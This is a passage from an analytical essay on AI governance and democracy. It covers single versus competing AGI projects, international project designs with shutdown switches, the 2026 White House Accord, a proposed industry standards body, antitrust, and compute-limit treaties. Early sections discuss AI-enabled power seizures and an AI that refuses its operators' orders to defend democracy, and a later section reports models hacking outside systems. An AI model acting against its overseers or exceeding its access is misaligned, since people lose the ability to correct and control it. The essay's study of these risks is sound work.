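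Several of these remedies are harder to apply to a single project. An army can't switch suppliers if there is only one. Outsiders are less likely to discover a hidden loyalty if everyone with the skill to look for it works for the project. Forethought's 2024 note adds that a single project would face no commercial pressure to sell its best models, so everyone else would have to use weaker ones. It would also probably be closer to the president, who has limited attention to divide among developers. The law could require the project to sell access and forbid it to lobby or buy media companies. But a later government could drop those rules, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling to survive.

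Competition is not a complete safeguard either. A president could pressure five companies at once, or one company could get so far ahead that the others no longer mattered.

Some people think democracy would not survive superintelligence under any of these arrangements. If the head of a government laboratory decided to seize power with the system it had just built, the system would defeat any army the president sent, and the laboratory would refuse if Congress ordered it to hand the system over. They therefore expect a dictatorship by default, even if a democracy builds the system and the system does exactly what its owner wants.

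The argument allows two exceptions. In the first, AI improves slowly, many people control the best systems at every stage, and no new generation is strong enough to overpower all the copies of the last one. In the second, the AI protects democracy and refuses orders that would violate people's liberties. *The Manhattan Trap* similarly says that a superintelligence would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, as we want soldiers to do when given an illegal order.

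Both exceptions have drawbacks. Spreading powerful AI widely also spreads the ability to misuse it. And if nobody can order an AI to stop defending democracy, nobody can correct it when its makers have given it a bad idea of what democracy is. This conflicts with corrigibility, one of the conditions Rost set for an AI with authority.

The default is also less certain than the argument implies. A new system depends on electricity, chips and staff, and its owner needs time to turn the system's ideas into weapons. The army might still win in the first weeks. If leads remain as short as in Abiri's figures, the owner's opponents may soon have AI that is nearly as good. These are reasons to stop any one group from getting far ahead, but a large part of the reason people want a single project is so that it can do that.

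### An illustrative calculation

A hypothetical example with invented numbers can show how the danger of accidents trades off against the danger of a coup. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent. A single project with the same 2 per cent risk looks almost five times safer.

Suppose the single project also creates a chance *q* that somebody uses it to seize power, that five competing developers create no such chance, and that a seizure would be as bad as a catastrophe. The single project avoids both disasters with probability 0.98 × (1 − *q*), and the five developers avoid both with probability 0.98⁵. The single project is therefore safer only if *q* is below 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8 per cent.

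Nobody knows what *q* is, and the break-even point moves a great deal when the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Risk of catastrophe from five developers | The single project is safer if its risk of a power seizure is below |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 9.6% | 7.8% |
| Racing doubles each developer's risk to 4% | 18.5% | 16.8% |
| Regulation halves each developer's risk to 1% | 4.9% | 3.0% |
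| Without outside critics, the single project's own accident risk rises to 5% | 9.6% | 4.9% |
| All five developers share the same flaws and always fail together | 2% | 0% |

The last row matters because developers use similar methods and hire from the same small group of researchers, so a flaw that one overlooks may well be in everybody's models. If they all fail for the same reason, five developers are no more dangerous than one, and the single project loses its advantage. The truth is probably between that row and the first.

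Good internal checks could lower *q*, perhaps by a lot, though the people running the project would have the best opportunity to weaken those checks. There may also be some risk of a coup with five developers, which would make the single project look better. Someone who thinks human extinction is much worse than a dictatorship would accept a higher *q* than the table allows.

Forethought concludes that a single project is "probably net bad", but stresses how uncertain this is. It puts the chance of doom from AI that escapes human control at under 10 per cent, lower than many others in the field do. A reader with a much higher estimate could accept everything Forethought says about coups and still prefer a single project.

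### Designs in between

A government could centralise only the most dangerous steps. Forethought suggests a project that trains and tests the most capable models and then lets several companies adapt and sell versions that are nearly as good. Or companies could keep developing AI themselves but need a central body's approval before training anything much more capable. This second design seems especially promising, because the central body could refuse anyone permission without itself having the strongest AI.

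In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio proposed a multilateral network of laboratories to research safe AI and defences against "rogue AIs", meaning powerful systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not anybody intended them to. If several governments oversee the laboratories, none of them can secretly turn the whole network to its own purposes, and researchers in one laboratory can check the work of another. However, a network would have more sites to secure than a single project. It also wouldn't stop private companies from building dangerous systems, so it would need to be combined with regulation or limits on computing power.

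Several countries could instead own one project together, as they did with Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how it worked. The United States could have built the network alone, but it shared the project to help win over developing countries in its rivalry with the Soviet Union. When Intelsat began in 1964, the United States had 60.1 per cent of the votes. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent, so it had to persuade at least some of the Europeans. If members couldn't agree on certain matters, such as budgets and launches, within 60 days, the extra share fell to 8.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so with their votes the United States could then approve a launch even if the Europeans objected.

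A later proposal, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), adapts these rules to AI. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which are essential to making advanced chips. The United States would get 52 per cent of the shares and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

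The second of those conditions is the one that restrains the United States. Companies may buy some of the remaining shares, but their shares carry no votes. If companies bought all of the 23 per cent on sale, and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, just over two-thirds, but it would still need five other founders to agree.

The proposal has other safeguards besides votes. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut the centres down. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, which nobody could decrypt without the consent of two-thirds of the founders. An American president who wanted to use the project for a coup would therefore need help from foreign governments, which gives American voters some protection too. But the protection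 is weaker once the model is running, because someone who controls the building may be able to copy the decrypted weights. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter edition of the same proposal, concedes in a footnote that the United States might refuse the shutdown switches. It suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them.

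Shared ownership protects against dictatorship more than it supports democratic control. Forethought admits that the arrangement is unjust to most of the world's people, whose governments would have little or no say. Even in the founding countries, voters would have only indirect control, through an elected government that appoints a representative to the board supervising the contractor. National legislatures could make up for some of this by debating the treaty before ratifying it and requiring the board to publish its votes and reasons.

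Intelsat also shows that a dominant country can give up power. Its first agreements were temporary, and the definitive ones, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent and took management of the system away from an American company. Forethought wants its AI treaty to be temporary too, and replaced no more than five years after AGI arrives. But satellites didn't give the United States enough power to ignore its partners, and it needed other countries' permission for ground stations on their territory. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) raises the possibility that the first AGI project could turn into a de facto world government. A country in charge of such a project might see no reason to renegotiate. The limits on its power would have to be in place, built into the hardware where possible, before the AI was strong enough to let the country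 ignore them.

The case for concentration supports having a single authority over developers better than it supports having a single developer. Someone has to be able to stop a careless company, set security standards and keep competitors from neglecting safety, but a regulator with the power to refuse permission could do this with several developers. In Winner's terms, a single project is strongly compatible with safe control because it makes some of the work easier, but nobody has shown that safe control requires one.

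A single project might become the least dangerous option if governments turned out to be able to protect only one set of weights, or if regulators repeatedly failed to slow a race that was making accidents likely. Even then, Congress could debate and authorise the project openly, with an independent board and foreign partners who could shut it down, so a president who set it up through emergency contracts would be choosing to do without those checks.

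## Company executives as the people in control

At the end of 2026, no US regulator could refuse a frontier developer permission to train a more capable model, use it in-house or release it. Company executives still make those decisions. California and New York require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, while the federal government has mostly asked developers to supervise themselves.

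### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up if they train and deploy frontier models:

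1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from breaking into other people's systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

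Banks organise their risk controls in much the same way, but government examiners then inspect the banks. None of the accord's four layers sends the auditor's findings beyond the company's own directors to a regulator, Congress or the public. The auditor can find that a company's controls work as intended, but it has no say over whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The accord is voluntary, and the Beijing newspaper 新京报's *加强对前沿人工智能模型的安全管控 美国多家科技企业签署协议* (2026) notes that it lists no penalties for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start", and that Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

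A public promise can still have legal effects. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has long taken companies to court for breaking their own published privacy policies. A developer that advertised an independent audit and never had one done might face a similar case.

### What the federal government can do now

One day after the signing, news broke that the FTC was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible harm to consumers (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) connects the inquiry with scrutiny of security incidents that the public had not known about. By mid-October the agency had subpoenaed both companies for documents on recent safety incidents (Curi, 2026, *Scoop*; CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic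 and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

A company has to answer a subpoena whether or not it has signed anything, so the inquiry could expose facts that the accord lets directors keep private. But the FTC mainly looks at whether a company deceived its customers or treated them unfairly. The law it enforces fits a chatbot that misleads its users much better than a model that might help someone make a pathogen. The FTC also usually acts only after something has gone wrong, and it has no power to license a model before release.

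Other federal action has given the public even less control. In August the White House and the leading companies agreed on a voluntary framework for frontier models, and the government kept the framework private. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller developers were unhappy about this. Voters can't consent to rules they aren't allowed to read. Some test methods may need to be secret, but an attacker would learn very little from a framework's rules.

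The administration has also tried to stop the states from regulating AI themselves. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarises a White House proposal, not yet law in July, that would override state AI laws and create no new regulatory bodies. Much of the executives' freedom therefore comes from a policy that safety doesn't require and that a different Congress or president could end.

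### The planned Standards Authority

For a while the companies seemed likely to get a regulator. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led body that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Six days later Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said that the industry and the government might soon agree on one.

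OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it, Anthropic and Google were working on their own AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gives the body's planned name and notes that the companies had first wanted federal oversight.

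The fullest description of the proposed authority is in *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had considered a partnership with the government, but the effort stalled. They now hoped to launch the authority by early 2027 and run it without government supervision. It would support outside safety tests before a model's release, write rules for reporting incidents, turn the companies' earlier promises into specific standards and decide who is qualified to audit developers. The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June, about becoming its chief executive.

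FINRA is a poor precedent for an unsupervised body, because its authority depends on a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Who must join | By law, nearly every firm that sells securities to the public | No law makes any developer join |
| Who approves the rules | The SEC approves most of them and can change them | No public agency |
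| What happens to rule-breakers | FINRA can fine them or bar them from the business | It could expel them, but they could go on building models |
| Who hears appeals | The SEC, then the courts | No public agency |

An episode from the 1990s shows why the supervisor matters. The economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers in many leading Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at investors' expense. FINRA's predecessor, whose members included those dealers, had done little about it. The SEC investigated, censured the organisation in 1996 and had it spend an extra $100 million on enforcement. If the Standards Authority neglected its job in the same way, no agency would have the power to correct it.

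Supervision also solves a constitutional problem. American courts are wary of letting private bodies use government power. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. In a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier asks whether a similar body for AI would be lawful. A purely voluntary authority largely avoids this problem, but only because it has no government power.

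The working group is also discussing whether the authority should test models for safety and dangerous capabilities itself, which the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does now. A second set of tests would be useful, but if the industry's tests replaced the government's, public officials would lose some of the little direct knowledge they have.

Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, argues that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. The Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small American exchange, has proposed AI safety standards that come closer to this arrangement, because a private organisation wrote them but had to file them with a public agency. The draft standards, described in Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With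 The SEC* (2026), would require an annual independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, with public reporting. They would bind only companies listed on that exchange, so a developer could avoid them by listing elsewhere.

### When cooperation on safety looks like collusion

Rival developers have good reasons to talk. If one of them finds that a training method produces deceptive models, the others should know. A company may also be willing to delay a dangerous model only if its competitors delay theirs. But American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and an agreement to delay releases looks very much like one.

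In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

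To win, the subscribers would have to show that the companies made an agreement. Several executives can say publicly that AI is moving too fast without promising to slow down. But a court would want to know what they said to each other in private, and they would have many more occasions to meet through a standards body or the accord, whose signatories promised to meet regularly.

The risk depends on what the companies agree to do. A shared warning about a security flaw leaves them free to compete. A common test, open to any developer, is usually defensible too, although the largest companies might design it so that small ones can't afford it. A joint promise to hold back new models for six months is much harder to defend, because customers would lose the benefits of competition.

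Good intentions may not justify an agreement to limit competition. A society of engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider whether the engineers were right, because Congress had already chosen competition, and told them to take such arguments to Congress.

That ruling is inconvenient for AI companies, but it makes democratic sense, because a private agreement to slow down would decide for everyone how long to wait for new medicines and how much danger to accept, and voters could not reverse it. If Congress ordered all developers to pause, companies that obeyed would not be colluding. A legislature could also permit certain safety talks, require minutes and let an antitrust official attend. In *AI & Antitrust*, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question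 from the US Chamber of Commerce (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for sharing warnings, but a coordinated pause needs a law.

### Who sets the level of risk

The companies have a reasonable defence. They know more about their models than anyone else does, and Frazier agrees that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks or judging the companies' safeguards. Congress has not acted, although the companies have asked it to. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal framework, published around the same time as a bipartisan draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. Voluntary limits are also better than none. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord "in many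 ways a positive step" but thinks it leaves other questions unanswered.

Each of these points justifies less power than the executives have. Their knowledge is a reason to consult them and to make them share what they know, but like Dahl's nuclear specialists, they have no special authority on moral questions. The government is ignorant partly because it lacks money and access, which Congress could change. The third point is true as long as the alternative is nothing, but a voluntary system can make it more likely that nothing else is done, because politicians can say that somebody is already dealing with the problem.

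Critics object that executives are deciding how much risk the public will bear. Basu cites two reports from the week of the accord that support this objection. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Securities law requires companies to disclose such risks to potential investors, who can decline to buy shares, but everyone else bears the risk too and has no such choice. The New York Times also reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

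Even an honest and careful executive has an incentive to accept too much risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model would earn a company $10 billion but carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, twice the profit. But the company can't lose more than it is worth. If it is worth $1 trillion, its expected loss is only $1 billion, so releasing the model gives it an expected gain of $9 billion. The release would still benefit society overall if users gained more than $10 billion on top of what they paid. An executive may sincerely believe that users would gain that much, but has little financial reason to check.

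Competition makes this worse, since a company that holds back may lose the $10 billion to a rival. Liability insurance could help if the law required it, but no insurer could pay for a $20 trillion disaster. This is why governments don't leave nuclear reactor safety to the owners' judgment.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A dispute in 2026 complicates the case for government control. In February the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department said that it did not want to do either, but that a supplier could not dictate how the armed forces used what they bought.

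When Anthropic refused to back down, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. Seven months after the dispute began, Amodei, whom Basu calls a "MAGA bogeyman", signed the accord at the White House.

The department had a serious democratic argument. Voters can replace the president but not Amodei. If a company could veto military operations, voters would lose control over part of the country's defence policy. A future executive might use the veto to protect a foreign customer or to hamper a president he disliked.

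Anthropic's supporters could answer that elected officials sometimes threaten the people who elected them. The South Korean soldiers who were slow to carry out their orders in 2024 helped save their parliament, and a company that won't supply tools for mass surveillance may do something similar. A promise to stay within the law offers limited protection, because Congress wrote much of that law before AI. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from commercial brokers. Combining these records into a profile of every citizen used to take more analysts than any agency had, but AI could do it cheaply.

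Refusing to sell a product is also a much weaker power than governing. The department could still go to another supplier, and OpenAI quickly made its own agreement, which it said contained similar limits. A company would have a real veto only if it were the sole supplier or could switch off a model during an operation. The government could have just ended the contract. It also tried to cut Anthropic off from other business, which gave every other supplier a reason not to refuse.

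But a refusal protects citizens only if the other suppliers refuse too. If they agreed to refuse together, they might face the same accusation of collusion as they do over slowing down. Any company can also change its policy when it gets a new chief executive or runs short of money. Congress had not voted on either of the disputed uses, so neither side could cite a recent public decision. A statute could forbid mass surveillance by AI regardless of who supplied the model, or allow it under a judge's warrant, and voters could hold their representatives responsible for the choice.

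## Preventing others from building dangerous AI

Rules for the leading developers don't stop unknown developers from building dangerous AI. If a small company, a foreign ministry or a lone programmer could build AI that does catastrophic harm, somebody would have to find them before they finished, which means watching many people who have done nothing wrong. This task is the most likely to create a real conflict between safety and democracy because it could restrict everybody, while most other tasks of safe control restrict the organisations that run AI.

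### Ayres and the plutonium economy

In the mid-1970s, the US government was considering whether to let power companies recycle plutonium from used reactor fuel. In *Policing Plutonium*, the legal scholar Russell Ayres (1975) asked what guarding the plutonium would require.

Plutonium in used fuel is hard to steal because the waste around it is so radioactive that anyone moving the fuel needs massive lead containers. Recycling would extract the plutonium, which would then travel between plants in packages a few people could carry. A small group might use some of it, along with supplies from ordinary shops, to build a bomb as powerful as a thousand tons of TNT.

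Ayres expected the safeguards to spread beyond the plants. Congress had already let the Atomic Energy Commission investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of plutonium workers, and a plant in Oklahoma was giving lie detector tests that included questions about union membership and talking to reporters. The police would then use informers and wiretaps against outsiders who might want plutonium. Judges were unlikely to stop them, since they had refused none of 816 wiretap applications in 1971 and only five of 860 in 1972. If someone did steal plutonium, instruments could hardly detect it from a distance, so officers would have to search whole neighbourhoods house by house. A threat to blow up a city could bring martial law.

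He thought judges would allow all this one exception at a time, because none would want to be responsible for losing a city. He therefore wanted the government to weigh the cost to civil liberties before it licensed recycling, while it could still easily refuse. (Winner used the case to show how hard it is to argue with necessity once a technology is running.)

The United States never tested the prediction. President Carter deferred commercial recycling indefinitely in 1977, mainly to discourage the spread of nuclear weapons. France went ahead, with vetted workers and armed convoys, and has not needed martial law. But France has had no known theft of enough plutonium for a bomb, so its experience doesn't show whether such a theft would lead to the measures Ayres feared most.

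Stolen model weights would be even harder to recover than plutonium, since a thief can send copies to several countries within hours. A government that lost dangerous weights would have much more reason to monitor what computers everywhere were running than to search homes.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Ayres worried about one material, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would happen if some future invention made mass destruction easy for almost anyone. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

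Nuclear weapons turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. Bostrom imagines a history in which a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass were enough to make one. In that history, governments could have closed physics departments and confiscated glass, but people would still have destroyed cities.

His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

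- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing crimes, even ones that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom distinguishes four ways it could happen.

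| Type | Source of the danger | Bostrom's example | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Home-made nuclear bombs | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain by doing something devastating | A nuclear first strike that the enemy can't answer | Global governance |
| 2b | Very many people gain by doing slight damage | Much more severe global warming | Global governance, sometimes with policing |
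| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that careful people miss | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution by whoever goes first |

He sees little hope of halting technology in general or of changing human motives enough. That leaves extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He illustrates what the policing could involve with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears cameras and microphones around the neck. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and refers anything suspicious to an officer. He estimates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

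Bostrom doesn't recommend building it. He isn't sure whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He claims only that the more probable the hypothesis is, the more reason people have to favour increased surveillance and global governance. They would have to weigh that reason against others, including the danger of despotism, and he doesn't say which are stronger. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in certain biology laboratories.

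Even so, Bostrom's argument leaves little room for democracy in the worst cases. If one person could kill billions with a home-made pathogen, a country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else. He compares such a country to a failed state that shelters terrorists, even if it refused because its constitution protects privacy. Its voters would have no right to choose differently. He adds that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, it would be enough for a single dominant superpower to impose the remedy on everyone.

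Universal monitoring would also put many innocent people under suspicion. Suppose one person in a million is planning mass murder, and the system catches every plotter but wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. In a country of 300 million, the police would have the names of 300 plotters and about 300,000 innocent people, or a thousand for every plotter. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which is a tenth of that ratio.

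### Doubts about the danger and the cure

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe, but Bostrom's argument holds even if only a few do. One person in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide, and with some weapons a single person could cause a catastrophe.

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, describes an opposing "Friendly World Hypothesis", that humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make its destruction nearly inevitable, even if governments stay as weak as they are. Nielsen takes both hypotheses seriously and shows why past safety can't settle which is true. He imagines a planet with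 magnesium sand and an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which normally puts fires out. Its inhabitants would have no reason to fear fire until their chemists learned enough to start one, which could then spread across the planet.

Other critics think Bostrom gives up too soon on stopping dangerous technologies. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, point to the 1976 treaty against hostile weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research after the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War. Bostrom accepts bans on particularly dangerous lines of work, so the disagreement is mostly about how often bans would succeed. Weather weapons are an easy case because they had shown little clear military value, while governments and companies expect AI to be far more useful.

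Cremer and Kemp also warn of "response risk", the danger that a remedy will itself do harm. Bostrom concedes that one such remedy, a world government, might never allow anyone to try an alternative if people with a pernicious ideology controlled it. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask whether such powers would serve humanity as a whole or only those who already dominate it. They see a danger that a global security elite, working within the existing hierarchy of states, will control "existential security", though they leave open that it could instead bring necessary collective measures against global threats.

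Harsh control might create the people it is meant to stop. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* illustrates this with Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which a scientist brutalised during China's Cultural Revolution invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence about how common such people are, but if even one could devastate civilisation, a policy that embittered millions would be too risky.

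### How much surveillance AI would need

Bostrom classifies a race to build superintelligence as type 2a, because each developer has a reason to launch an unsafe system before its rivals do. Preventing that takes agreements between states and rules for companies, and he sees no clear way that surveillance of citizens would help. AI would become a type 1 danger if individuals could build or run a dangerous system themselves. So how much surveillance safety requires depends heavily on how much such a system costs.

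For now, training the most capable models takes facilities that are very hard to hide. Epoch AI (September 2026), in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, estimates that the largest one in operation, Colossus 2, has 946 megawatts of computing equipment, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Satellites and electricity companies can find such a site. Chip production is even more concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC uses them to make most of the world's leading AI chips.

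A government can monitor a few factories and giant data centres without troubling ordinary citizens, and American law already has a justification for doing so. Ayres discusses a 1972 case in which the Supreme Court allowed officials to search a gun dealer's storeroom without a warrant because he had chosen a closely regulated business and knew inspections came with the licence. The owner of a huge data centre makes a similar choice. Ayres points out that this reasoning doesn't justify a police search of a whole neighbourhood, because the residents have made no such choice.

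Smaller clusters of chips would be harder to monitor. Thousands of firms, universities and hospitals own them or rent time on them, so inspectors would need a register of chips, and cloud companies would have to check their customers' identities and report suspicious use, as banks already do to prevent money laundering. These measures are intrusive and expensive, but a legislature can limit them and courts can insist on warrants. The task is also growing fast, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is doubling every nine months (Epoch AI, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, October 2026).

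If people could train dangerous models at home, inspectors would have to know what private computers were calculating to stop them. Those computers also hold people's letters, medical records and plans for protests. A government that could read all of this could learn what every opposition group planned, and citizens who suspected this might stop organising. Such surveillance would damage both people's privacy and their ability to control the government.

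Training is getting cheaper because methods and chips are both improving. Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If chips also deliver twice as much computing per dollar every two years, the cost of training a model to that level halves four times in two years, or once every six months. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train in 2025. The table starts with a dangerous model that costs about the same to train.

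| Years after the first such model | Cost of training its equal | Who could afford it | What inspectors would have to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 million | Large companies and states | Chip factories and giant data centres |
| 3 | $8 million | Many companies and some criminal groups | Medium-sized clusters and cloud customers |
| 5 | $500,000 | Small firms and wealthy individuals | Clusters of a dozen or so advanced chips |
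| 8 | $8,000 | Millions of people | Home computers |

These dates are rough. Ho and colleagues estimate a halving time of five to fourteen months, which would put the $500,000 model about three and a half to seven and a half years away. Progress may also be slower at the bottom of the table. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that much of the improvement appears only at large scale and that small models have gained far less.

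But people don't have to train a model themselves if a developer has published the weights of one. They can download it, remove its safeguards and run it on far less hardware than its training took. If a developer published the weights of a dangerous model, inspectors would immediately be in the situation in the bottom row of the table. Keeping surveillance light therefore depends on preventing such releases as well as limiting who can train models.

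### Three ways to limit computing power

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes that governments prohibit AI that is highly autonomous, general and superhuman all at once, while encouraging powerful tools that lack this combination. Developers would have to measure and report the computing power they use. The law would cap the computing power used to train a model and also the amount used to run it, since a system with more computing power can work faster. Security features in the chips, like those in modern phones, would help enforce the caps. Developers of the most dangerous systems would be strictly liable for harm, so an injured person would not have to prove carelessness.

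Most of these measures would bind chip makers, data centre owners and developers, first under national laws and later under treaties. Remote locks on chips need more care than the other measures, because whoever can disable a chip has power over everyone who relies on it. A legislature would have to decide who gets that power and who can overrule its holders.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published a much stricter plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues (2025), is a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022. Runs between 10²²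 and 10²⁴ calculations would need monitoring. Owners would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025.

An unregistered cluster just under the limit on clusters would be too slow to break the ban soon, unless somebody found a much better method of training. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second and might manage 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, sixteen of them would perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ a second and take about five years to reach 10²⁴.

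The draft therefore also bans research that would make training much more efficient or help people evade inspection. Governments would have to keep track of certain researchers and what they were working on, even while training remained expensive. This ban is the part of the treaty most at odds with democratic freedoms because, unlike a chip register, it makes some ideas illegal. The public might also be unable to judge the ban without seeing the banned work. Narrow definitions and open courts would reduce the danger to democratic freedoms but not remove it.

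The treaty would bind the states that joined and, through their laws, companies and researchers. Members could also respond to a dangerous project in a state that stayed out, with measures including sabotage and military strikes on the project's hardware, so the treaty would affect people who had no vote on the rule.

The United States already restricts computing power abroad, though for a different purpose. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026) that a rule in force since 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

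| | Aguirre's limits | MIRI's draft treaty | US chip-access rule |
|---|---|---|---|
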